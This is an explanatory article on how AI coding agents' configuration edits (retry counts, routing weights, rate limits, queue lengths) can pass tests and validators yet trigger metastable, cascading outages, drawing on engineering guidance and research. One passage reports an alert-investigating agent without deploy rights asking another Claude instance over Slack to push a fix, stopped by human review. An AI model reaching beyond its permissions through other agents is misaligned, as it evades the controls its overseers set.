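# Configuration changes proposed by AI coding agents: how they can pass automated checks and still cause cascading outages

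## How a configuration change reaches a live service, and where coding agents come in

Serving configuration is the set of values that control how a live service handles traffic, such as how long a program waits for an answer, how often it tries again, how many requests it accepts, and which servers receive them. Engineers usually keep these values in files separate from the program so that they can change the service's behavior without rewriting the program. AI coding agents, which edit code repositories, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, now edit these files too. A bad value can pass every automated test and still take a service down, sometimes through a cascading failure, in which load or errors from one failed part overload the next.

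*Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter of Google's guidance for engineers who run large services, divides a system into its software, the data it works on and its configuration. It loosely defines configuration as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior". Changing the software requires rebuilding and redeploying it, which can take a long time. Changing a setting is quicker, so engineers use settings to respond to emergencies. But the effects can still be large. For example, one bad firewall rule can lock administrators out of their own system. Configuration is also often kept where it isn't or can't be tested.

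Four settings come up often. A timeout is the longest time that a client, the program that sends a request, will wait for a reply. A shop's checkout page might wait two seconds for the payment service and then show an error. Timeouts exist because a waiting client ties up memory and connections, but a very short timeout causes other failures. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a system with a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked well except just after deployments, when new servers first had to open secure connections, which took longer than 20 milliseconds.

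A retry count is the number of times a client resends a failed request; a photo app might retry an upload twice before giving up. A rate limit caps the requests a service accepts in a given period. If the limit is 100 per minute for each customer, the service refuses a customer's 101st request in that minute. A routing weight sets the share of traffic that goes to each destination, such as 95% to the old version of a service and 5% to the new one. Istio's *Traffic Management* describes timeouts, retries and percentage splits as settings for proxies, which are helper programs that run alongside each service and carry its traffic. An engineer using Istio can therefore change all three without editing the service's own code.

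### From pull request to running machines

Many teams keep configuration files in a repository, a shared store that preserves every earlier version. A change starts as a pull request, a proposed set of file changes that others can check before it enters the main version. Both people and coding agents can open pull requests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical arrangement, in which someone assigns the agent a task and it works in its own temporary environment. There it reads the repository, edits files, and runs tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious code). The agent can open only one pull request per task, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes.

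By default the agent can read only the repository it received with the task, although its owners can give it wider access. This limit may hardly matter for ordinary bug fixes, but it can matter a good deal for serving configuration. A client's retry setting and the capacity of the server it calls may well be in different repositories, and the capacity may not be in any repository.

Automated tests, validators and scanners then run on the pull request. The simplest check on a configuration file confirms that its syntax is valid. Semantic validation also checks whether the values make sense. Google's examples of values that would fail are a reference to a directory that does not exist and a request for a thousand times more memory than the machine has.

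Repository owners decide whether a failed check stops a pull request. GitHub's *Managing protected branches* explains that they can block pull requests that fail their checks or lack a set number of approving reviews. GitHub's *About protected branches* states that a required check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" still satisfies the requirement, so a pull request can meet all its requirements even if one of the checks never ran.

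A person or a language model then reviews the pull request and comments on it or approves it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two added precautions for Copilot's work. If a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked for the change does not count, so someone else must approve it. Automated workflows, which often include the tests, also do not run until a person has looked at the changes and started them, though owners can turn this precaution off.

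Merging writes the change into the main version, but the running machines may not have it yet. Google's chapter distinguishes committing a configuration from applying it. Between the two, a tool may translate the file into plain data. Some organizations run this step at the merge, while others run it periodically and accept a delay. A distribution system then sends the new values to the machines, where programs load them. Google advises engineers to log the commit separately from its application to the machines, because people trying to end an outage need to know quickly which edits went into the change they suspect.

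### Why configuration often travels faster than code

Large operators release new software gradually. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, sends a new release to its own employees' traffic first and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If something looks wrong at any stage, the system can revert the release automatically. Until late 2025, the company's configuration changes did not go through this process. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after two large outages in November and December of that year, explains that the company's distribution system sent a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds. In both outages, a faulty change spread across the network before anyone could observe its effects on a small part of it.

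Cloudflare describes this speed as a deliberate feature because its staff sometimes have to respond to an attack across the whole network at once, though it concedes that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary. According to Google's report on a June 2025 outage, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields also replicated around the world within seconds and crashed the programs that read it in every region. Google had rolled out the code that couldn't handle blank fields one region at a time, but it had not done the same with the policy change that triggered the crashes.

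A configuration change can take effect quickly, partly because a new setting needs no build and a running program can often pick it up without restarting. The change can also have a wide effect. Many programs may read the same value from one shared file or table, so editing a single line changes the behavior of all of them together.

Configuration changes can be applied gradually, as Google's chapter recommends. By the spring of 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration in steps, monitors the effect and rolls changes back automatically. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up reports that most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. It is much less clear how many smaller organizations have anything comparable.

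### Pull requests, direct action and advice

News reports about "AI outages" tend to treat three situations as one. The AI tool may write a pull request, act directly on the production system, or only advise an engineer, who then acts. Different safeguards and different evidence apply to each.

An agent's pull request goes through all the safeguards described above before it reaches the live service, at least where the owners have turned them on. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found agent pull requests that changed application code together with build pipelines, container definitions or infrastructure as code (files that declare servers, networks and permissions for a tool to build automatically).

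At some companies this is already the normal way to produce software. In August 2026 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's model Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. He also reported that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that an internal version of a product called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, with AI reviewers, risk tiers and human approval as controls.

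The 80% figure is for one company, which also sells the tool, and it covers all kinds of code. Clinton gives no separate figure for serving configuration. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, eight times as many changes would mean eight times as many faulty ones for checks and reviewers to catch. Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), the announcement of a podcast episode on safe configuration rollouts, also links faster development with AI to a greater need for safeguards, but offers no data.

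When an agent changes a live service directly, it skips the pull request, so reviewers have no file changes to read and the repository's checks don't run. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a tool for operating services on the company's cloud, can run any command in the cloud's command-line tool, including commands that modify configuration, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. The agent's permissions and run mode control what it can do. In review mode, a person must approve each operation that changes the infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *Run modes*. In autonomous mode, the agent carries out the operation and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, and it is the agent's general default, but a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode unless someone changes it.

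The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report linking Amazon's coding tool Kiro to a service interruption in December 2025. Amazon disputes this account and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The dispute concerns what the tool and its user could access in production, rather than a pull request that a reviewer should have stopped. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

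Advice is the hardest of the three to trace. When an engineer makes a change on an AI tool's advice, the change carries the engineer's name, and the repository may contain no sign that AI was involved. A study that counts pull requests by agents will miss such changes. Amazon says that in one incident at its retail business, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company adds that AI-written code played no part in that incident or in the others it reviewed at the same meeting.

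The boundaries between the three can also fail. Anthropic runs an agent that investigates alerts. It can read production logs, write documents and post messages, and it sometimes drafts a fix, but it has no permission to deploy one. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent, on its own initiative, used Slack to ask another instance of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's access includes whatever the agents it can contact are able to do, so a company that wants to keep a tool in an advisory role also has to restrict which agents it can contact.

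### A retry setting goes from one to four

Suppose that several services in a company share one backend, a service that other programs call and that users never see directly. The backend can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally gets 600. Now and then a call to it fails for no obvious reason and a user sees an error message. Someone gives the problem to a coding agent. The agent finds that the calling services send each request once and then give up, and it opens a pull request that changes one line of their configuration:

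```
- max_attempts: 1
+ max_attempts: 4
```

The number includes the original attempt, so a request that keeps failing now goes out four times. Nothing else in the file changes.

The justification is a good one. Failures between services are often brief or partial, as Amazon's article on retries points out, and the same request frequently succeeds on a second try. Where failures are rare, the additional traffic is small. The number is not eccentric either. gRPC, a widely used framework for calls between services, has no retry policy by default, but the sample policy in gRPC's *Retry* sets the maximum number of attempts to 4. An engineer who copied the documentation would arrive at the same value. (The sample also makes the client wait before each retry, and gRPC offers a separate throttle that pauses retries when too many calls fail.)

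The arithmetic looks just as favorable. Say that 1% of attempts fail, at random and independently of one another. With a single attempt, about 6 of the 600 requests fail every second. With four, a user sees an error only if all four attempts fail, and the probability of that is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. At 600 requests per second, that comes to one visible error roughly every 46 hours. The price is a little more traffic. A second attempt follows 1% of requests, a third follows 0.01% and a fourth 0.0001%, so the average request produces

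1 + 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 ≈ 1.0101

attempts. The backend would receive about 606 requests per second where it used to receive 600, still far below its limit of 1,000.

A reviewer who repeated this calculation would find no mistake in it. The new value is a valid whole number, the file still parses, and a test in which one call fails and the next succeeds would now pass instead of failing. But the calculation assumes that failures occur at random, regardless of the load on the backend, and Amazon's article warns that retries can make things significantly worse when overload causes the errors. Nothing in the edited file would prompt anyone to examine that assumption, because neither the 600 nor the 1,000 appears there.

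## Models of overload: why ordinary traffic can be enough

Once an overloaded backend falls far enough behind, nearly every request fails, and each failure triggers another request. The favorable arithmetic for the retry change did not account for this because it treated failures as random. Simple models can show how far behind a backend has to fall before it can no longer catch up. In the retry example, a stall of 1.5 seconds is enough to prevent recovery if clients wait one second for each answer.

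### A two-second stall

The backend in the example can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally gets 600. Suppose each client waits up to one second for an answer and the backend handles requests in the order they arrive. The backend then freezes for two seconds, perhaps because a database it depends on restarts, and afterward runs at full speed again.

If clients don't retry, 1,200 requests are waiting when the backend comes back. It completes 1,000 requests per second while 600 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 400 per second and is gone after three seconds. About 1,500 users see an error, including those who sent a request in the first half second after the backend came back. Users who send requests after that get an answer.

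Now let clients make four attempts, resending as soon as a request times out. The table compares the two cases second by second.

| Second | One attempt: arrivals | One attempt: backlog | Four attempts: arrivals | Four attempts: backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 (frozen) | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 600 | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
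| 5 | 600 | 0 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| 6 | 600 | 0 | 2,400 | 6,800 |

From the fourth second on, the backend receives 2,400 requests per second, 600 each of first, second, third and fourth attempts. It completes 1,000 of them, so the backlog grows by 1,400 per second. Every request now waits longer than one second, and the client has timed out by the time the backend reaches it. No user gets an answer, even though the freeze is over, the backend is working at full capacity, and users never sent more than 600 requests per second.

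Engineers call this multiplication of traffic "retry amplification." A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that started it, called the trigger, has ended. Here the trigger is the freeze.

The backend can recover only if it receives fewer attempts than it can complete. While every attempt times out, each user request becomes four attempts, so user traffic must fall below 1,000 / 4 = 250 requests per second before the backlog starts to shrink. Turning away half the users would leave 300 requests and 1,200 attempts per second, which is still too many. Setting the number of attempts back to one would work, because 600 is below 1,000, but someone would first have to suspect the retry setting. The change may be weeks old by then, and its only visible effects before the freeze were fewer error messages and a rise from 600 to 606 requests per second.

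### The general condition and its assumptions

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and said such failures were much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Brooker (2021) reviewed the paper admiringly but objected that people in control systems, health care and operations research had long known about problems of this type.

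Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, put the account into formulas after reading hundreds of public incident reports. In their version, a trigger raises the load or lowers the capacity until the system is overloaded. A feedback loop such as retries, called a sustaining effect, then keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. They call a system vulnerable if some trigger might leave it stuck in this way, and stable otherwise.

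For a single layer of retries, the boundary between the two is simple. Let L be the traffic of first attempts, A the maximum number of attempts and C the capacity, with L and C in requests per second. The system is stable if

L × A < C

and vulnerable if L × A exceeds C. Before the pull request in the example, L × A was 600, below the capacity of 1,000. After it, L × A was 2,400. One edited line made a stable backend vulnerable, with no change in its traffic, its hardware or its code.

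Huang and colleagues also allow for overload that reduces capacity. For instance, a long queue takes up memory, and some programs then spend more time reclaiming it. If W is the largest factor by which overload can reduce capacity, the condition for stability becomes L < C / (A × W). If overload halved the example's capacity, the safe level of traffic would drop from 250 to 125.

A vulnerable system can run for years without trouble. Whether it recovers from a trigger depends on how much the traffic has multiplied by the time the trigger ends. Huang and colleagues prove that the system recovers if this factor stays below C / L, which is 1,000 / 600, or about 1.67, in the example. A half-second freeze would do no harm, since no request would time out. By the last second of a two-second freeze, traffic has already doubled, which is above the limit.

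Operators also choose to run vulnerable systems because the alternative is expensive. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache in front that answers 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. To make the retry example stable with four attempts, its owners would need a capacity above 2,400 for a normal load of 600, and more than three quarters of it would usually be idle. Charapko (2024), who co-wrote the 2021 paper, argued in the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that staying out of the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible. So a reviewer can't reject a change just because it leaves the system vulnerable. The reviewer has to judge how vulnerable it is, which requires knowing the load and the capacity.

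The condition L × A > C describes the worst case. It assumes that users keep sending new requests at the same rate during the outage. Some will give up, which reduces the load, but others will press refresh, which adds attempts that no configuration file limits. The condition also assumes that clients use every attempt they are allowed, and many don't. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to the client libraries for Amazon's cloud services, the default mode has a quota that limits how much a client can retry overall. The quota exists partly because of the problem described here. Amazon reports that in 2016 it added such a limit to the libraries, which lets clients retry freely until they have used up an allowance, and after that only at a fixed rate. An agent that sets the maximum number of attempts to four is therefore making a much less dangerous change in a client with this protection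 than in a plain retry loop.

Waiting longer before each retry, which engineers call backoff, helps in a more limited way. If the clients in the example wait ten seconds before resending, the system recovers from the two-second freeze. The backlog clears well before the retries arrive. The retries then add 600 requests per second for two and a half seconds, which builds a queue of at most 500 requests and a wait of at most half a second. But if the backend freezes for a full minute, each user request will again have up to four attempts in circulation, and these will total 2,400 per second however long the clients wait between them. With a fixed number of attempts and a steady stream of users, backoff lets the system survive a larger trigger but leaves the worst-case bound at 250.

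The last two assumptions matter most. They are that the backend does as much work on a failed attempt as on a successful one, and that the work on failed attempts benefits nobody.

### The collapse needs wasted work

Suppose the backend accepts only as many requests as it can answer within one second and refuses the rest immediately, using no capacity to do so. It still faces a burst of retries after the freeze, but the 1,000 requests it completes per second are now all for clients that are still waiting, and those clients don't retry. Since only 600 new requests arrive per second, the number of unsatisfied clients falls by at least 400 per second until the burst is over. Some users will see errors, because a client can use up all its attempts during the burst. But the overload can't sustain itself as long as first-attempt traffic is below capacity, whether clients are allowed four attempts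 or forty.

Refusing excess requests at once and cheaply so that the rest succeed is called load shedding. Real refusals cost something, since a server has to receive a request before it can turn it away. If a refusal costs a fraction c of the work of an answer, the most expensive request is one that the backend refuses A − 1 times and then answers. The backend is therefore sure to recover if

L × (1 + c × (A − 1)) < C.

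When c is 0, this reduces to L < C, the ideal case. When c is 1, it becomes L × A < C, the condition for stability in the previous section. If a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer, the backend in the example needs to do at most 600 × 1.3 = 780 units of work per second, and it recovers. If a refusal takes half as much work as an answer, refusing 2,400 attempts takes as much work as 1,200 answers. That exceeds the backend's capacity, so it can remain stuck refusing requests and answering none.

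Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a similar case in which user traffic starts slightly too high. A backend that can handle 10,000 requests per second receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which are retried a second later on top of the next 10,100, so the backend refuses 200, then 300, and so on. If user traffic later falls to 9,000, whether the problem goes away depends on how much work the backend must do to return a failure.

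Much of the waste comes from queues. In another of Google's examples, a request waits eleven seconds in a queue but the client allows only ten, so any work the server then does on it is wasted. The length of a queue, often set in a configuration file, can therefore determine whether a service recovers.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), written largely by researchers at AWS, shows that ordinary traffic can keep a server overloaded after a spike ends. The simulated server could handle 10 requests per second and normally received 5, with a five-second timeout and five retries. After five minutes, traffic rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. The server recovered if its queue could hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it was still stuck half an hour later, even though traffic was at half its nominal capacity.

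The likely reason is the time the server needs to clear a full queue. A queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, three times the timeout, so the server reaches every request too late. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request that enters it gets a useful answer. L × A is far above capacity in both cases. Exceeding capacity makes a collapse possible, and work wasted on requests that have timed out then makes it last. An agent asked to stop a service from dropping requests during busy periods could reasonably lengthen the queue, but this experiment suggests that doing so can turn a brief surge into an outage.

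### Retries multiply across layers

The example has one layer of retries, but a real request usually passes through several services. Say that the code in a user's browser calls a web server, the web server calls a backend, and the backend calls a database. Each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. When the database is failing, the backend tries it four times and reports an error to the web server. The web server calls the backend again, which causes four more attempts, and so on until the web server has also made four calls. By then the database has received 16 attempts. The browser repeats the whole process four times, so one click by one user can produce

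4 × 4 × 4 = 64

attempts on the database. Google uses the same figures. Amazon's version has five layers with three tries at each, which makes 243.

A request reaches these upper limits only if every layer uses all its attempts. But amplification is greatest when the database is least able to handle the extra load. With 64 attempts per request, a database that can handle 1,000 requests per second is certain to recover only if user traffic is below 1,000 / 64, or about 16 requests per second.

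Pull requests that change retry settings are hard to review because the number in the file is only one factor in the product. Changing a service from one attempt to four raises the worst case from 1 to 4 if no other layer retries, and from 16 to 64 if two others already do, but the edited line looks the same in both cases. Three agents in separate repositories could each make this change for the same good reason, each adding a multiplier that the other two can't see.

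For operations that use few resources, Amazon generally advises retrying at only one point in the stack. But if only the top layer retries, a failure at the bottom means all the layers in between have to repeat their work.

### Routing weights and lost capacity

Retries raise the load on a fixed capacity. A routing change can cause a similar collapse by moving a fixed load onto less capacity.

Suppose a service runs in five equal pools of servers, each at 70% of its capacity, so the total load is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 pools' worth. If one pool fails and the router divides its traffic among the others, each of them runs at 3.5 / 4 = 87.5%. Users may notice slower pages, but the service works. If a second pool fails, the load on each of the remaining three rises to 3.5 / 3, or about 117% of capacity. If pools crash when overloaded, the result is a cascading failure. One of the three soon goes down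 and leaves the other two at 175%, and the next crash leaves the last pool at 350%.

An edit to the routing weights can start this process without any machine breaking down. For example, an edit might change the weights of five equal pools from 20 each to 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10. The weights still add up to 100, so a validator that checks only the sum will accept them, and average use across the pools is still 70%. But the first two pools now each receive 30% of 3.5 pools' worth of traffic, which is 105% of what each can handle. If both crash, the other three can't carry the load.

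A milder edit may not cause an outage for months. If an agent sets the weight of one of five pools to zero to save money and gives the other four 25 each, those four run at 87.5% of capacity and every test passes. The service could previously survive the loss of one pool, but now the next pool failure pushes the remaining three to 117% of capacity.

As with retries, the outcome at 117% of capacity depends on how a pool behaves under overload. If the three pools can refuse the excess with little work, they keep serving three pools' worth of traffic, or about 86% of requests, but if they crash, they serve none. Google gives the example of a cluster that handles 1,000 requests per second until its neighbor fails and it starts receiving 1,200. It can't handle that many, and its rate of successful answers drops well below 1,000 per second. Load balancers react quickly, so such a failure can spread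 through a whole service within a couple of minutes.

Undoing the edit may not end the outage. As soon as a crashed pool restarts, the router sends it traffic that several pools used to share, and it crashes again, even if no client ever retries. Google describes a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests per second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because only a fraction of the servers would be up at any moment. If that fraction were 10%, traffic would have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second. In the five-pool example, a pool that comes back alone can carry 1 / 3.5, or about 29%, of normal traffic.

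### Rate limits that are too high or too low

A rate limit in front of the example's backend should be between the normal traffic of 600 and the capacity of 1,000. A limit of 800, for example, lets all ordinary requests through and stops a surge or a burst of retries before the backend falls behind, as long as it counts retries as well as first attempts.

If someone raises the limit to 5,000, perhaps because a customer complained about refusals, the service behaves as before on a normal day. But the limit no longer protects the backend, which will collapse long before traffic reaches 5,000. Limits for individual clients can each look low and still allow too much traffic in total. Twenty clients with a limit of 100 requests per second each can together send 2,000.

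Setting the limit too low can increase traffic, because clients may treat a refusal as a temporary error and try again. At a limit of 500, the limiter refuses at least 100 of the 600 requests that arrive each second. AWS describes a client library that automatically retries requests that a service has refused because too many came at once. Suppose that clients make up to four attempts, that the limiter chooses at random which ones to refuse, and that refused attempts don't count toward the limit. The 600 requests per second then turn into about 1,385 attempts, each with a 64% chance of refusal. The backend answers 500 of them, the limiter refuses 885, and 100 users per second still get an error.

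If a separate machine can refuse requests with little work, there is no further damage. If the backend has to refuse them itself, and each refusal takes half as much work as an answer, its total work comes to about 943 units per second. A limit meant to protect the backend would have pushed it from 60% to 94% of its capacity while it served fewer users than before.

Even a well-chosen rate limit can become too high when servers crash. Google warns that rate limits often ignore the health of the service as a whole, so they may not stop a failure that has already begun. If half of the servers behind the limit of 800 have crashed, the remaining capacity is 500, but the limiter still admits 800.

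### What the 2025 analysis computes

Worked examples like these show that a collapse is possible, but not how likely it is or how long it would last. An engineer could find out by testing the real service under load, but a single test can take a day or more to set up and run. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical model that gives an approximate answer much faster. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by an overlapping team, presents the same approach with less mathematics and more testing.

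Their main example is a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally gets 9.5, with a timeout of nine seconds and three retries. In a simulation, they raised traffic to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds. After traffic returned to 9.5, the queue stayed full for at least another 600 seconds.

The model describes the server with two numbers. The first is the count of requests in the queue or in progress, and the second is the count of failed requests waiting to be retried, which the researchers call the orbit. At random moments, one or both numbers change by one. The arrival rate, the server's speed, the timeout and the number of retries determine the average rate of each change. A longer queue makes a new request more likely to time out and add to the orbit. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, meaning that its next step depends only on its current state.

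For any pair of values, the researchers can draw an arrow in the direction in which the system tends to move. Drawing a full map of these arrows takes milliseconds. In the main example, the arrows point toward an empty queue while the queue is short. From a length of about 65, when many requests are timing out, they point toward a full queue and more retries. Without retries, the arrows all point toward an empty queue if the server is faster than the traffic and toward a full one if it is slower. The researchers suggest that this is why standard queueing theory covers metastability so little.

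Solving a set of linear equations for the same chain gives the expected time for a full queue to return to its average length. This time rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

Alvaro and colleagues also define metastability exactly. Choose a few resting states, such as "queue and orbit empty" and "queue and orbit full". Let p be the largest probability, over all the resting states, that the system moves from one to another before it returns to where it started. Let q be the smallest probability, over all other states, that the system reaches some resting state before it returns. With N states in total, the system is metastable if

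N × p / q

is much smaller than 1. In plain terms, the system soon falls into one of the resting states from anywhere else and then hardly ever crosses to another. The researchers prove that each resting state corresponds to an eigenvalue close to zero in the matrix of transition rates, which gives them a more reliable way to estimate very long recovery times than solving the equations directly.

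When one setting was varied at a time, the main example was metastable for arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 per second, server speeds between 9.5 and 10.5, timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds, and queue lengths above 90. Outside the ranges for arrival rate, server speed and timeout, the system has a single resting state that it settles into from any starting point, so it either always recovers or always fills up. Lengthening the queue beyond 90, however, never brings the system out of the metastable region. Configuration files typically set timeouts and queue lengths, and in this model changing either one alone was enough to make the system metastable.

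A second example, based on an industrial service, has two servers in series. Traffic is 0.5 requests per second, about 18% of the 2.8 that the second server can handle. But the first layer allows five retries and the second allows three. If those are in addition to the first attempt, one request can become 6 × 4 = 24, and 0.5 requests per second can become 12. In the model, the system takes an estimated 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behavior.

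How reliable such figures are depends on what they were checked against. Alvaro and colleagues used a more detailed simulation, which follows each request separately, as the ground truth. Their model did not match it at first, so they ran the simulation 100 times from an empty start and 100 times from a full one, and used a search program to adjust the model's arrival rate and timeout until the two agreed closely. The arrival rate changed only slightly, from 9.5 to 9.43, but the timeout rose from 9 to 10.54 seconds. This shows that the model can imitate a simulator in a setting where it has been tuned to do so, but it is weaker evidence about real services.

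In the companion paper, Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the failure with the queue of 150 in an emulator. The emulator runs on Amazon's real communication software but only pauses where a real service would do its work. The results broadly matched the simulation, except that the share of retries after the surge was 20% higher, for reasons the researchers had not yet found. They say the findings have little practical value until a test on the actual service confirms them. They report that they were already using the method to warn AWS teams about risky configurations, but do not say how often the warnings proved right.

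The simple bound for recovery is capacity divided by attempts per request, which in the main example, with three retries, is 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests per second. Yet the simulated server recovered quickly when the researchers limited traffic to 8 requests per second after the surge. A full queue of 100 takes ten seconds to clear, only slightly longer than the nine-second timeout, so a small reduction in traffic is probably enough for some answers to arrive in time again. Recovery is certain below the bound but still possible above it, where predicting it requires a more detailed model or a test.

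### Where the newer accounts depart from the older one

Huang and colleagues define a metastable failure as an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. Alvaro and colleagues keep most of this account, but their definition doesn't refer to overload or a trigger, or label any state as good or bad. Bronson and colleagues had described the failed state as a permanent overload, whereas in Alvaro and colleagues' 2025 model even a full queue always drains eventually, though this may take minutes or months. With this model, an engineer can calculate metastability from the settings before anything has gone wrong.

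Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) reject more of the older account in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They argue that it addresses a symptom, persistent overload, rather than the cause, which lies in how components react to one another.

The model starts with components that can each recover from a disturbance on their own. Each has a "potential", a number that measures its distance from a good state and that its own actions never increase. For a server, the potential is the number of waiting requests beyond what it can process in one step. For a client, it is the number of unanswered requests above some threshold. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each one has some action that can raise the next one's potential or keep it from falling. The client resends requests to get answers, which lengthens the server's queue. The server processes its queue in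 order and spends its time on stale retries, which leaves the client's newer requests unanswered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that every metastable failure requires such a cycle. Whether a cycle actually leads to failure depends on scheduling, by which they mean anything that determines the order of events, including queues, timers and the operating system. In their model of a retry storm, a server processes 35 requests per step and normally gets 30. The server recovers from a short surge, but a longer one leaves a backlog that grows without limit.

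Under the older account, the remedy is to reduce the load or add capacity. Based on their diagnosis, Farahbakhsh and colleagues would instead have the server keep first attempts and retries in separate queues and serve the first attempts first. After the two-second freeze in the retry example, first attempts would then behave as they do in the one-attempt columns of the table, and their backlog would clear in three seconds. The backend would use its remaining capacity for retries. It would recover at 600 requests per second, without traffic having to drop below 250. This only works if the server can tell a retry from a first attempt.

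They also argue that exponential backoff, in which each wait is a multiple of the one before, eliminates the failure. In their model, clients retry forever, so ever longer waits steadily reduce the rate of retries from each unanswered request. If clients instead stop after four attempts, the arithmetic above implies that a long enough freeze still leaves the backend stuck.

They also object that the older definition misses failures that don't look like overload. They cite an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program called a cluster manager was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. Some servers crashed, and the rest became too busy to send the regular signals that showed they were running. The manager treated them as failed, put them to sleep and woke others. Because servers go to sleep faster than they wake, there were always too few active, and those became too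 busy to send their signals as well. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The case is somewhat less exceptional than the paper suggests, because the servers missed their signals only when overloaded. Still, an engineer who looked for full queues and retries would have found neither. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new manager that delays each sleep command until the replacement servers have had time to wake. They proved that it recovers in a simplified model, where servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active.

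The two newer papers also disagree with each other. The 2025 model by Alvaro and colleagues tracks only the number of waiting requests, not their order. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, in their 2026 theory, think this leaves out something essential, since a queue of 100 fresh requests will behave very differently from a queue of 100 stale ones. Alvaro and colleagues make up for some of the lost detail by tuning their model to simulations, and in return they get recovery times, which the 2026 theory doesn't provide.

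Someone checking a configuration change against the older account or the 2025 model needs to know the traffic, the capacity, the timeout and the number of attempts allowed at every layer. Checking it against the 2026 account requires a map of which components react to which. At the gaming platform, nothing in the code of either the servers or the cluster manager indicated the cause.

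## Experiments on tests and validators: what a pass does and does not show

Each kind of automated check verifies one property of a pull request. A pull request that raises the retry setting from one attempt to four passes all the common checks, even though the new value lets a two-second freeze turn into a lasting overload.

### The retry change, check by check

A format check confirms that a program can read the file. For YAML, a common format for configuration files, this means checking indentation, quotation marks and how names are paired with values. The pull request replaces one digit with another, which can't break any of these.

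Schema validation checks the file against a schema, a formal list of the available settings and their allowed values. If the schema requires the number of attempts to be a whole number of at least 1, 4 and 40 are both valid. The schema could also set a maximum, but no single maximum suits every service. The backend in the example is certain to recover only if clients make a single attempt, whereas a backend with the same capacity but traffic of 100 requests per second could allow nine.

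A generous maximum retry count wouldn't help either. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, searched 200 popular Python projects and found 73 retry configurations that stated a count, which was above five in 32 of them. A maximum of five would reject all 32 but still accept the change to four.

A unit test runs a small piece of the program by itself, often replacing the services it calls with mocks that return prepared answers. In a typical retry test, the mock fails once and then succeeds, so a client with four attempts passes. The mock never slows down, however many calls it receives. It would reveal the retry problem only if it simulated the backend's queue and capacity. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of coding agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits, and notes that such tests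 guarantee success only if the mocks match the real implementations.

Tests may also not run the changed lines at all. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) analyzed 4,882 pull requests by five agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, and in almost two thirds of the Python pull requests they ran none. These figures are for program code, and coverage figures normally leave out configuration files because their lines aren't executable.

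An integration test starts real services and confirms that they can communicate. If it sends ten requests per second to an otherwise idle backend and each request is tried up to four times, the backend receives at most 40 requests per second, or 4% of its capacity. Even a two-second freeze would leave only about 30 requests waiting, which the backend would clear in 0.03 seconds.

Infrastructure tools such as Terraform can also print a preview of what they would create, change or delete. This is a good way to catch an edit that would delete a database. For the retry change, the preview shows only one changed value. Terraform produces the preview by comparing the files with its record of the existing infrastructure, and that record doesn't include traffic.

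A policy scanner compares the file with a set of rules. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) used 70 rules from the open-source scanner Checkov in an experiment on AI repairs. The largest groups of rules concern missing encryption, excessive access rights and network protection. Scanners for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, can check settings that are slightly more relevant to cascading outages. For example, they can require a program to have a health probe, which lets Kubernetes restart it when it stops responding. But this rule does not cover how many requests other programs send.

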